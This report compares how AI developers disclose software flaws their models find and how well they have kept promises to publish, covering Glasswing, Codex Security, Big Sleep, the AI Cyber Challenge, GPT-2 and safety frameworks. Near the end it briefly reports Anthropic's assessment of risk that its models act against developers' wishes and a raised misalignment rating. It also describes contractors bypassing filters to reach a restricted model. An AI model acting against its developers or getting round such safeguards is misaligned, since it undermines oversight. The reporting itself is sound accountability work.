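In May, Anthropic pointed to the bottleneck in checking and repairing flaws and gave three other reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within their 90 days, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason was sound in May but explained much less by November, when many of the reports were over five months old. Some patches may still be unannounced, but overload now has to explain most of the gap between flaws reported and flaws known to be patched.

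By May, maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and the share of reports they answered has fallen since. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg described such reports as "easy to generate" and "hard to process". Each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. Maintainers also receive the same bug from several people running similar tools. Once a maintainer has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick. If each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports took half a working day to assess, they would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work, much of it unpaid.

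Anthropic announced in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which it can repair without volunteers. That is about 29 times the number of open-source patches on its dashboard. The difference is consistent with the view that depending on volunteers slows repairs, although an internal "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability in a public library.

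OSS Scanner deals with part of the problem by skipping the outside firms. Projects that join get Claude's reports directly, before any person has checked them. When Anthropic introduced the service, it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Maintainers hear about flaws sooner, but they also have to do the checking that Anthropic used to pay for. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), published four months earlier, argued that AI developers were finding flaws faster than anyone could sort them and should take on more of the burden.

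The service is voluntary, which answers some of that criticism. A project's core maintainers must enrol it, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Pixread would probably be eligible, because it opens untrusted files and thousands of programs depend on it. But its two volunteers would be unwise to join if they were already behind on such reports. Stenberg wrote that curl joined because reports of flaws and bugs help the team improve the software. He also thought somebody else with a good model would probably have found the same bugs and reported them anyway.

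Schneier found the low number of patches "weird" in June and suspected "something fishy about the data". The shortage of people to check and repair flaws explains most of what puzzled him. His complaint that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the data is harder to answer, because Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws without identifying most of them and has not explained why the number of rejected findings fell.

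About 200 flaws that maintainers had patched by August were still not marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger in November. The shortage of volunteers cannot explain this either, because only Anthropic can update the ledger. At curl, by contrast, Stenberg posted all 45 reports as public issues within days, before the team had decided which were real, so that anyone could help assess them. He could do this safely because Claude had rated almost all of them as low severity. Anyone can now check the team's verdicts against the reports.

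## How do OpenAI, Google and other developers handle flaws their AI finds?

OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing the flaws it finds. Google promised a public list of the flaws that its AI agent Big Sleep finds, and it published the first 20 entries in August 2025. Neither company seems to have promised a report on a whole programme by a set date, as Anthropic did for Glasswing. The strictest requirement to publish came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Finalists had to release their systems as open source.

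### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI adopted its policy for flaws in other people's software in June 2025, ten months before Glasswing. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix properly.

Under the September 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only if the vendor or maintainer agrees. It may publish without their agreement if, for instance, attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer does not respond or is not working on it diligently, or publication would serve the public interest. If OpenAI reported the Pixread flaw and the two volunteers answered every email but never wrote a patch, OpenAI could publish after a month, after three years or never, and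 still be following its policy.

OpenAI's policy is stricter about checking, requiring one of its security engineers to review every finding from an automated system before the company sends it. Anthropic, by contrast, had sent most of its reports without an outside firm's review. But OpenAI reserves the right to depart from its policy, which states that it does not "form the basis for reliance by any party".

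Hundreds of the flaws Anthropic reported probably passed its 90-day deadline unpublished, which makes open-ended timelines look less unreasonable. In practice, the two companies may treat a slow maintainer in much the same way. But Anthropic's deadline let outsiders work out that it was late, and a deadline also puts pressure on vendors that could work faster.

### From Aardvark to Codex Security

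OpenAI built its first security agent, Aardvark, to read code, try to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and propose patches. OpenAI gave it to selected partners in a private test in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects, and ten of the flaws it discovered in open-source software had received CVE numbers.

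In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 14 CVEs, but the list of examples at the end has 16 CVE numbers, perhaps because the total leaves out two flaws that somebody else also reported. The examples include three flaws in the encryption library GnuTLS and two in GOGS, a program for hosting code. Anyone can look up the CVE numbers, so the list is easier to check than the much larger totals that followed.

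By April, OpenAI said Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. By June, the agent had scanned over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Most of this code probably belongs to customers, so outsiders can't see the flaws or the repairs. The automatic count, about seven times the human one, may include findings that disappeared because somebody deleted or rewrote the code for other reasons.

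In July, OpenAI released the command-line program for Codex Security as open source but kept access to the scanner restricted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

### OpenAI's restricted models

In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme to vet security professionals for wider access (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers got it first. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme as a whole, because it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did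 not promise there to report what they found.

OpenAI and Anthropic at first held back different things, although Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* treats OpenAI's programme as a counterpart to Anthropic's Glasswing. Anthropic withheld a model that was far better at writing exploits than anything it sold, while OpenAI mostly withheld more compliant versions of models that were already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes that first version as "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability". Because there was less new danger to justify OpenAI's restriction, there was also less reason to expect a public account of it.

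In June, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. In one test, it turned 39.5% of the known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On 10 August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to users with "Daybreak Red" access, the less restricted of two levels. In OpenAI's own test, this model carried out 95% of advanced security requests, while the general model it was built on carried out 1.5%.

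The closest parallel to Mythos Preview is OpenAI's Astra. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in this model, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework for rating dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release and was giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber in the meantime. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company announced its first results within days and gave transparency as the reason. But evidence of what a model can do does not show which flaws it has found or whether maintainers have fixed them.

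OpenAI made two narrower promises, both without dates. In May it said "a future technical deep-dive" would describe some of the serious flaws GPT-5.5-Cyber had helped to confirm. In August it promised a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date". It is unclear whether either has appeared.

### What OpenAI has published about its findings

OpenAI described one discovery in detail when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model had found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the first, V8 skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The second flaw let the attacker get past a barrier that normally contains such damage. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber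 Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the problem as CVE-2026-15903, and Google has fixed it.

The same announcement makes much larger claims that nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI reported at least five flaws in "a popular mobile operating system", three critical ones in a popular database, and over 400 in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give an attacker more control of a machine. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not name the projects and was still working with others to report and repair the flaws. Leaving out the names is normal before a patch exists. But the announcement also has no hash commitments, so even after the kernel's developers publish their fixes, outsiders won't be able to show that OpenAI had those 400 findings in August.

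OpenAI publishes more regular figures for Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects that it founded in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI pays for security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before anything reaches the maintainers. According to Trail of Bits, each project that takes part gets an engineer full-time for a week. Curl was one of the first to join.

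The programme grew between August and November. The first column gives OpenAI's figures from August, and the second gives those on its *Daybreak* page in November.

| | 11 August 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 | 65 |
| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches written and tested | 263 | 661 |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | 143 | 458 |

Maintainers accepted 315 patches from OpenAI in 82 days, or nearly four a day, while Anthropic recorded three a day over a similar period. OpenAI's patches went to far fewer projects, with an average of about seven accepted per project. Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects and knew of fewer than one patch per project on average.

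This is some evidence that sending an engineer with a finished patch works better than sending a report. The comparison is rough, though, because OpenAI's "issues" include unconfirmed findings, some accepted patches may fix ordinary bugs, and a maintainer can accept a patch long before releasing it. OpenAI also chose projects that wanted help.

The page gives only totals, without listing the flaws or patches, and it is unclear whether Trail of Bits keeps a list elsewhere. When the programme was new, The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* noted that many findings were still under coordinated disclosure, which left little for independent reviewers to examine. Accepted patches in open-source projects are already public, so OpenAI could link to most of the 458 without revealing anything new. It would have reason to withhold a link only if the link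 would draw attackers to a security fix that users have not yet installed.

### Google's Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero and DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws. Google runs the searches itself rather than selling access to a restricted model. Big Sleep's first published discovery was a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Project Zero reported it to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day, before the faulty code appeared in an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024).

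In *A summer of security*, published in the summer of 2025, Google made a lasting promise to report findings through its "industry-standard disclosure process" and said readers could follow all of Big Sleep's publicly disclosed flaws on its issue tracker. The promise covers a list of individual flaws, which is more than OpenAI has offered. But the list includes only flaws that Google has already disclosed, so it does not commit the company to disclosing any particular flaw.

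The first 20 entries appeared that August. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* quoted Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, who linked the announcement to "our commitment to transparency in this space". Google rated the flaws as high, medium or low impact. It withheld the technical details because maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws, but readers could already see what kind of software was affected. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported flaws in the Redis database, a multimedia framework and printer software, among other programs.

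Like Project Zero's early notices, the list gives users a warning that Anthropic's ledger withholds until the disclosure window closes.

It is unclear how many flaws the list now contains and how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed. It is also unclear whether Project Zero's 90-day deadline covers Big Sleep. The phrase "industry-standard" in Google's announcement suggests a similar deadline, but the announcement gave no number of days. Google planned a full technical briefing on Big Sleep at two security conferences that August, but this report has no clear record of what it presented.

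### CodeMender and the complaint about missing patches

The volunteers who maintain the video software FFmpeg objected that Google was reporting valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop", according to Chin, Kim and colleagues in *OSS-CRS*.

CodeMender, another Google agent, writes the patches. Popa and Flynn reported in *Introducing CodeMender* (October 2025) that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over six months. CodeMender can also rewrite old code to make a whole class of flaw harmless. For instance, Google used it to add automatic size checks to parts of libwebp, an image library. The checks would have stopped an earlier attack that used a libwebp flaw to break into iPhones.

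Google at first kept its CodeMender agent to itself, and its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. C and C++ projects that already use the service now get a suggested patch with eligible reports, unless they opt out. In *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google promised to send nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code and said its engineers were still reviewing the patches by hand.

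The July announcement gave no new number of fixes, so the last clear count is still the 72 from the previous October. Popa and Flynn had also promised technical papers and reports "in the coming months", but it is unclear whether those have appeared. If they have not, Google is late, since more than a year has passed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

For DARPA's contest, 42 teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help, and seven reached the final, each receiving $2 million. Finalists had to agree to release their systems as open source in order to compete and collect prizes, according to DARPA (2024).

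The contest's organisers could publish findings more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI because they had planted most of the flaws in copies of real programs. Describing the planted flaws put no users at risk. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, which went through coordinated disclosure.

Four of the seven teams released their systems on the day of the results. DARPA promised the other three "in the coming weeks", along with the contest's challenges, activity records and other data, in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the fifth for 10 August, and ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped to run the contest, later counted five released systems in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. AIxCC's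 *Open Source Archive* now links to the final versions of all seven, as the finalists had agreed.

The organisers were slower with the data, some of which came months after the promised "coming weeks". Six months after the final, the competition database, the full challenge code and the vulnerability data were still "pending public release", so Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had to get them from the organisers for their paper *SoK*. The archive now offers the challenges and the scoring software, but it is unclear whether the whole database is public.

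Chin and colleagues examined all seven released systems and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud service that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had added a version or instructions for running their systems locally.

Chin and colleagues include members of the winning team and were presenting their own replacement platform, so they had a reason to stress these problems. Running Atlantis on the new platform, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. This showed that the code was useful once somebody adapted it, but a duty to publish code doesn't include a duty to make it work elsewhere.

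The contest did better than the companies on independent checking. OSTIF, a nonprofit that supports open-source security, chose the firm Ada Logics to reproduce the real bugs before anyone reported them to maintainers. The firm reproduced 27, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Woeste does not explain why DARPA had counted only 18, though further sorting after the final may have turned up more. Some of the 27 were not security problems under the affected project's own rules, and curl's maintainers decided the same about most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner. Maintainers had fixed others of the 27 in the meantime, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one.

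Woeste, who works for OSTIF, also reports that one finalist, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

### Does openness attract criticism?

Critics can check more of a developer's work when the developer publishes more. VulnCheck could count Anthropic's overdue flaws, doubtful severity ratings and missing fixes because Anthropic published a deadline and a ledger. Nobody can make these counts for Patch the Planet from OpenAI's totals, which omit reporting dates, severity ratings and project names. Similarly, Chin and colleagues needed the teams' released code to show that the contest's systems were hard to run.

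But much of the criticism has other causes. Schneier criticized Anthropic for what it withheld. FFmpeg's volunteers complained about reports Google sent them, and would have had the same complaint if Google had no public list. Anthropic also invited scrutiny by calling its model too dangerous to release and announcing tens of thousands of flaws. Openness probably explains the detail of the criticism of Anthropic better than the amount.

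Ranking developers by the number of failures that outsiders have found would be a mistake, because they did not all make the same promises. OpenAI never promised to publish flaws by a deadline, so its users and maintainers have no date to hold it to. Anthropic did, and has acknowledged missing its deadline for some serious flaws. DARPA missed its own loose deadline for some of the contest data, while the finalists kept their promise to release their systems.

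In the table, "unclear" means that an answer may exist. For example, Google may well know how many of the flaws Big Sleep found have been fixed by maintainers.

| | Stated deadline | Public list of findings | Count of fixes | Outside checking | Promised general report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days after a report; 30 or 45 from January 2027 | Yes, with projects hidden until the window closes | 629 open-source patches by 2 November 2026 | Paid firms review some findings; VulnCheck examines the ledger | Within 90 days; an interim update came on day 45 |
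| OpenAI | None | 16 CVE numbers in March 2026; a fuller list is unclear | 458 patches accepted by 1 November 2026 | Trail of Bits, its partner, reviews findings | None found; an undated "deep-dive" and system card, both unclear |
| Google, Big Sleep | Unclear | Yes, 20 flaws in August 2025; current total unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Conference briefing planned for August 2025; outcome unclear |
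| Google, CodeMender | None found | Unclear | 72 by October 2025 | Google reviews patches itself; maintainers decide whether to accept them | Papers "in the coming months" from October 2025; unclear |
| AI Cyber Challenge | "Coming weeks" from August 2025, for systems and data | Challenges public; full database unclear | 43 planted flaws patched; total for real flaws unclear | Ada Logics reproduced 27 real bugs | None found; the promise was for code and data |

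## How well have AI developers kept earlier promises to publish?

AI developers have published some promised material within days of the deadline and other material months late. In 2019 OpenAI was six days late in publishing its reasons for withholding a language model. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more than three months late with a safety framework. Several other promises had no date, so outsiders cannot tell whether those developers are late.

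### GPT-2

The closest precedent for the restricted release of Mythos Preview is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although it sometimes needed a few tries and occasionally made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk, so it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and released a version with 124 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from security research. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

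OpenAI promised there to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months", so the discussion was due on 14 August. In May it said that it would also share "a fuller analysis of language models' societal implications" at that point, along with the rules of thumb it used to decide on releases. It also announced a staged release, in which larger versions would follow as OpenAI learned how people used the smaller ones.

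| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help researchers build detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | The six-month report, and a model agreement for sharing GPT-2 with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | An updated report, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

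Based on the August date in Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, OpenAI delivered the promised discussion six days late, in a long report that covered what it had said it would. ADTmag (2019) reported the full release on 5 November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They sorted possible attackers into three groups by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to state-backed teams. The staff found people discussing misuse but no actual misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought the media attention after its own announcement had prompted much of the discussion.

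This result was narrow, because people planning a serious disinformation campaign have little reason to discuss it on a public forum, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. The public also did not have the full model before November, so the lack of misuse up to then mostly concerned weaker versions.

OpenAI's partners supplied evidence of how GPT-2 could be misused that did not depend on finding people who had misused it. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from *The New York Times*, according to OpenAI's August post. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute later showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about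 95% of the full model's text, but the company did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

OpenAI published these findings even though they were uncomfortable for a company about to release the model. It also explained why it went ahead with the release. Readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version's text, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company also wrote in its November post that it wanted to give others an example of a complete staged release.

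Critics objected to both the secrecy and the publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks when it withheld GPT-2, and that it was keeping independent researchers from studying those risks. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had helped recreate the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and one public version cost about $50,000 in computing.

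MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected more reactions to the August report. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Schneier made much the same complaint about Glasswing seven years later. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of his organisation.

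OpenAI's task was easier than Anthropic's because GPT-2's dangers were general. Describing them did not reveal an unfixed flaw in anyone's software, and OpenAI did not have to wait for volunteers to write patches. OpenAI's success is good evidence that a developer can publish a general account by a set date, but little evidence about whether one can publish thousands of individual flaws on time.

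### Voice Engine

Five years later, OpenAI held back another model and promised much less. The model, Voice Engine, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had planned to give as many as 100 developers access but reduced this to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, according to The Japan Times (2024).

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) offers "lessons from a small scale preview", most of which are examples of good uses. One partner used the voice model to read aloud to people who cannot read, and doctors used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech. The post also describes safeguards, such as watermarks and a rule that the original speaker must consent. OpenAI wrote only that the tests and public discussion would help it decide whether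 and how to offer the technology widely. It gave no date for the decision and did not promise to publish it or the test results behind it.

OpenAI followed up ten weeks later with *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024), which explains that the model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into speech that resembles the sample. The post also covers the model's history and repeats the safeguards, but it contains no results from the partners' tests. Readers did not learn whether anyone had tried to clone a voice without permission, or how well the watermarks survived editing.

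In May 2025 OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine with selected partners and told the news site TechCrunch that it was learning from how they used it (BGR, 2025, *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway*). That December it announced "broader access to Custom Voices", the name under which it had once planned to sell Voice Engine (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). Only eligible customers could use it, and OpenAI's current instructions for developers still limit voice cloning to them. The instructions also require the speaker to first record a set sentence giving consent.

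OpenAI therefore seems to have decided how to release the technology, and the restrictions may well be wise. There is no sign that it has published what the tests found or how they led to this decision, though it may have done so somewhere less prominent. The wording of its 2024 post did not commit it to publishing either. OpenAI withheld both GPT-2 and Voice Engine for fear of misuse, but GPT-2 was the only one for which it named a month when the public could expect an explanation.

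### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting the files that contain them, and paying outsiders who find flaws. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. None of the commitments had a deadline, and the companies meant to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

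Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. For each company and question, they searched for documents the company itself had published. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

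The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple got 13%. No company met every commitment.

Seven of the 30 questions covered the public reporting commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it. All except Apple listed inappropriate uses. But OpenAI, the top scorer, failed two of the seven questions because the team found no adequate report of its model's limitations or suitable uses.

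A company could score low without breaking a promise, because the team gave no credit for private work and companies had not promised to publish evidence on seven of the eight commitments. For example, 11 companies scored zero on protecting model files, but some may have had good security that they did not want to describe. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published something on each of the security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and the company scores it reports fit the lower one.

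Vague wording also made the scoring harder. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 cases, nearly a quarter, and the team attributes much of this to how the promises were worded. For instance, it could not say exactly what a company must do to keep a promise to protect children. When the meaning was unclear, the team gave credit for any constructive step, which probably raised some scores.

The commitments included no way to check whether companies followed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories should publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment. OpenAI gave itself six months for GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic gave itself three months for Glasswing.

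### Safety frameworks for the Paris summit

The next large set of promises was more precise. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The French summit took place in February 2025. A safety framework explains which risks a developer considers intolerable, how it will measure them, and what it will do if a model comes close to posing them. The signatories also agreed on what the frameworks should cover, so outsiders could check both the content and the publication date.

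The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its assessment on 19 February, just after the summit. It found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. By this strict standard, a company that published a good framework with one element missing would fail.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Ten of them are among the 16 companies that promised two governments in Seoul that they would publish a framework by a fixed date. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of these six may have published something that METR did not count, and some of the ten published late or left out required parts.

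xAI's case shows how a company can meet a deadline in form and miss it in substance. xAI's draft framework (2025) is dated 10 February, the day the French summit opened. But the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the version of Grok, the company's chatbot, that people were using. It also failed to explain how xAI would choose and carry out measures to reduce risk, according to TechCrunch's *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (2025).

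xAI planned in the draft to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on 14 May that the company had missed the deadline. TechCrunch found no acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, and there is no sign that the company later gave a reason.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a major new model, without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline. It covers current models such as Grok and describes numerical thresholds for risk. It was better than the draft, but it was not in place when xAI released Grok 4.

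Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities, limits and tests. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. This is a reasonable excuse for a small test, but a weaker one for a release that anyone could try, because users need to know about a model's risks when they start using it. Google had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Neither specified a number of days for publishing a model card, so whether Google was late depends on whether the experimental version counts as a release.

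### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has the best recent record on promises to publish on a regular schedule. On 24 February 2026, it introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it uses to manage catastrophic risks. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to publish detailed Risk Reports, "with some redactions", every three to six months, and linked to the first, *Risk Report* (2026).

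The second report was therefore due by 24 August, and Anthropic published it on 14 August. The next is due by mid-February 2027, if the company counts from the second report's publication.

In October 2025 Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for possible future duties under its policy. The report assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' wishes in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not zero. Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR.

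#### What the August report corrected

The August report reveals more than a company would if it only wanted to look good. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account of the report's main admission. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have shown what they missed.

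Anthropic then used a model to search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the models by asking for harmful material. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that it made other undiscovered mistakes of the same kind more likely.

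The February report rated this kind of risk as very low while the filters were still off, and it did not cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low, which is only one step higher on its scale. Still, the change shows that a developer can publish a confident safety assessment on time and be wrong about how its safeguards are working.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

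The report says that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets programs use Anthropic's models, and used it for work nobody had assigned to them. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters against biological weapons. An outsider told Anthropic about the problem in April, and the company cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's files or customers' data. At the time, Anthropic was telling the public that only chosen organisations could use the model, so the release was less restricted than outsiders knew.

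#### How good are the reports?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had doubted that the reports would be worth much. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He said this held only if Anthropic was not leaving out the worst information without saying so.

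METR was less satisfied with the first report's argument that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, including AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not find that the risk was high. METR had seen some unpublished material, so its objection did not come only from the redactions. METR (2026) published the original review in May, along with an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

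Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, check the draft of its August report against internal documents and messages. The review criticized one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and criticized Anthropic for completely removing an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair but did not fix everything before publication. Most companies would be less candid, but this review is no substitute for one by an outside human, since Anthropic trained the model and decided what to print.

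Anthropic now describes outside review more broadly than it practises it. In February it wrote that the policy requires such review only in certain circumstances and that its current models did not yet need it. By 23 July, its *Transparency Hub* described the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can demand an outside audit, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not asked for one.

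### What the kept promises have in common

| Result | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Anthropic's second risk report | 24 August 2026 | Published 14 August |
| Late by six days | OpenAI's discussion of GPT-2 | 14 August 2019 | Published 20 August |
| Late by 102 days | xAI's updated framework | 10 May 2025 | Dated 20 August |
| Late, if an experimental release counts | Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | On release, in late March 2025 | Published about three weeks later |
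| Partial | White House commitments, 16 companies | No date | Average score of 53% by the end of 2024 |
| Partial | Seoul frameworks, 16 companies | February 2025 | Ten companies on METR's list, some of them late or incomplete |
| Revised | Anthropic's first risk report | February 2026 | Published in February; one rating corrected in August |
| Not delivered, judging by METR's list | Seoul frameworks from six of the 16 | February 2025 | No recognised framework |
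| Too vague to judge | OpenAI's decision on Voice Engine | No date | Limited sales, with no published test results found |

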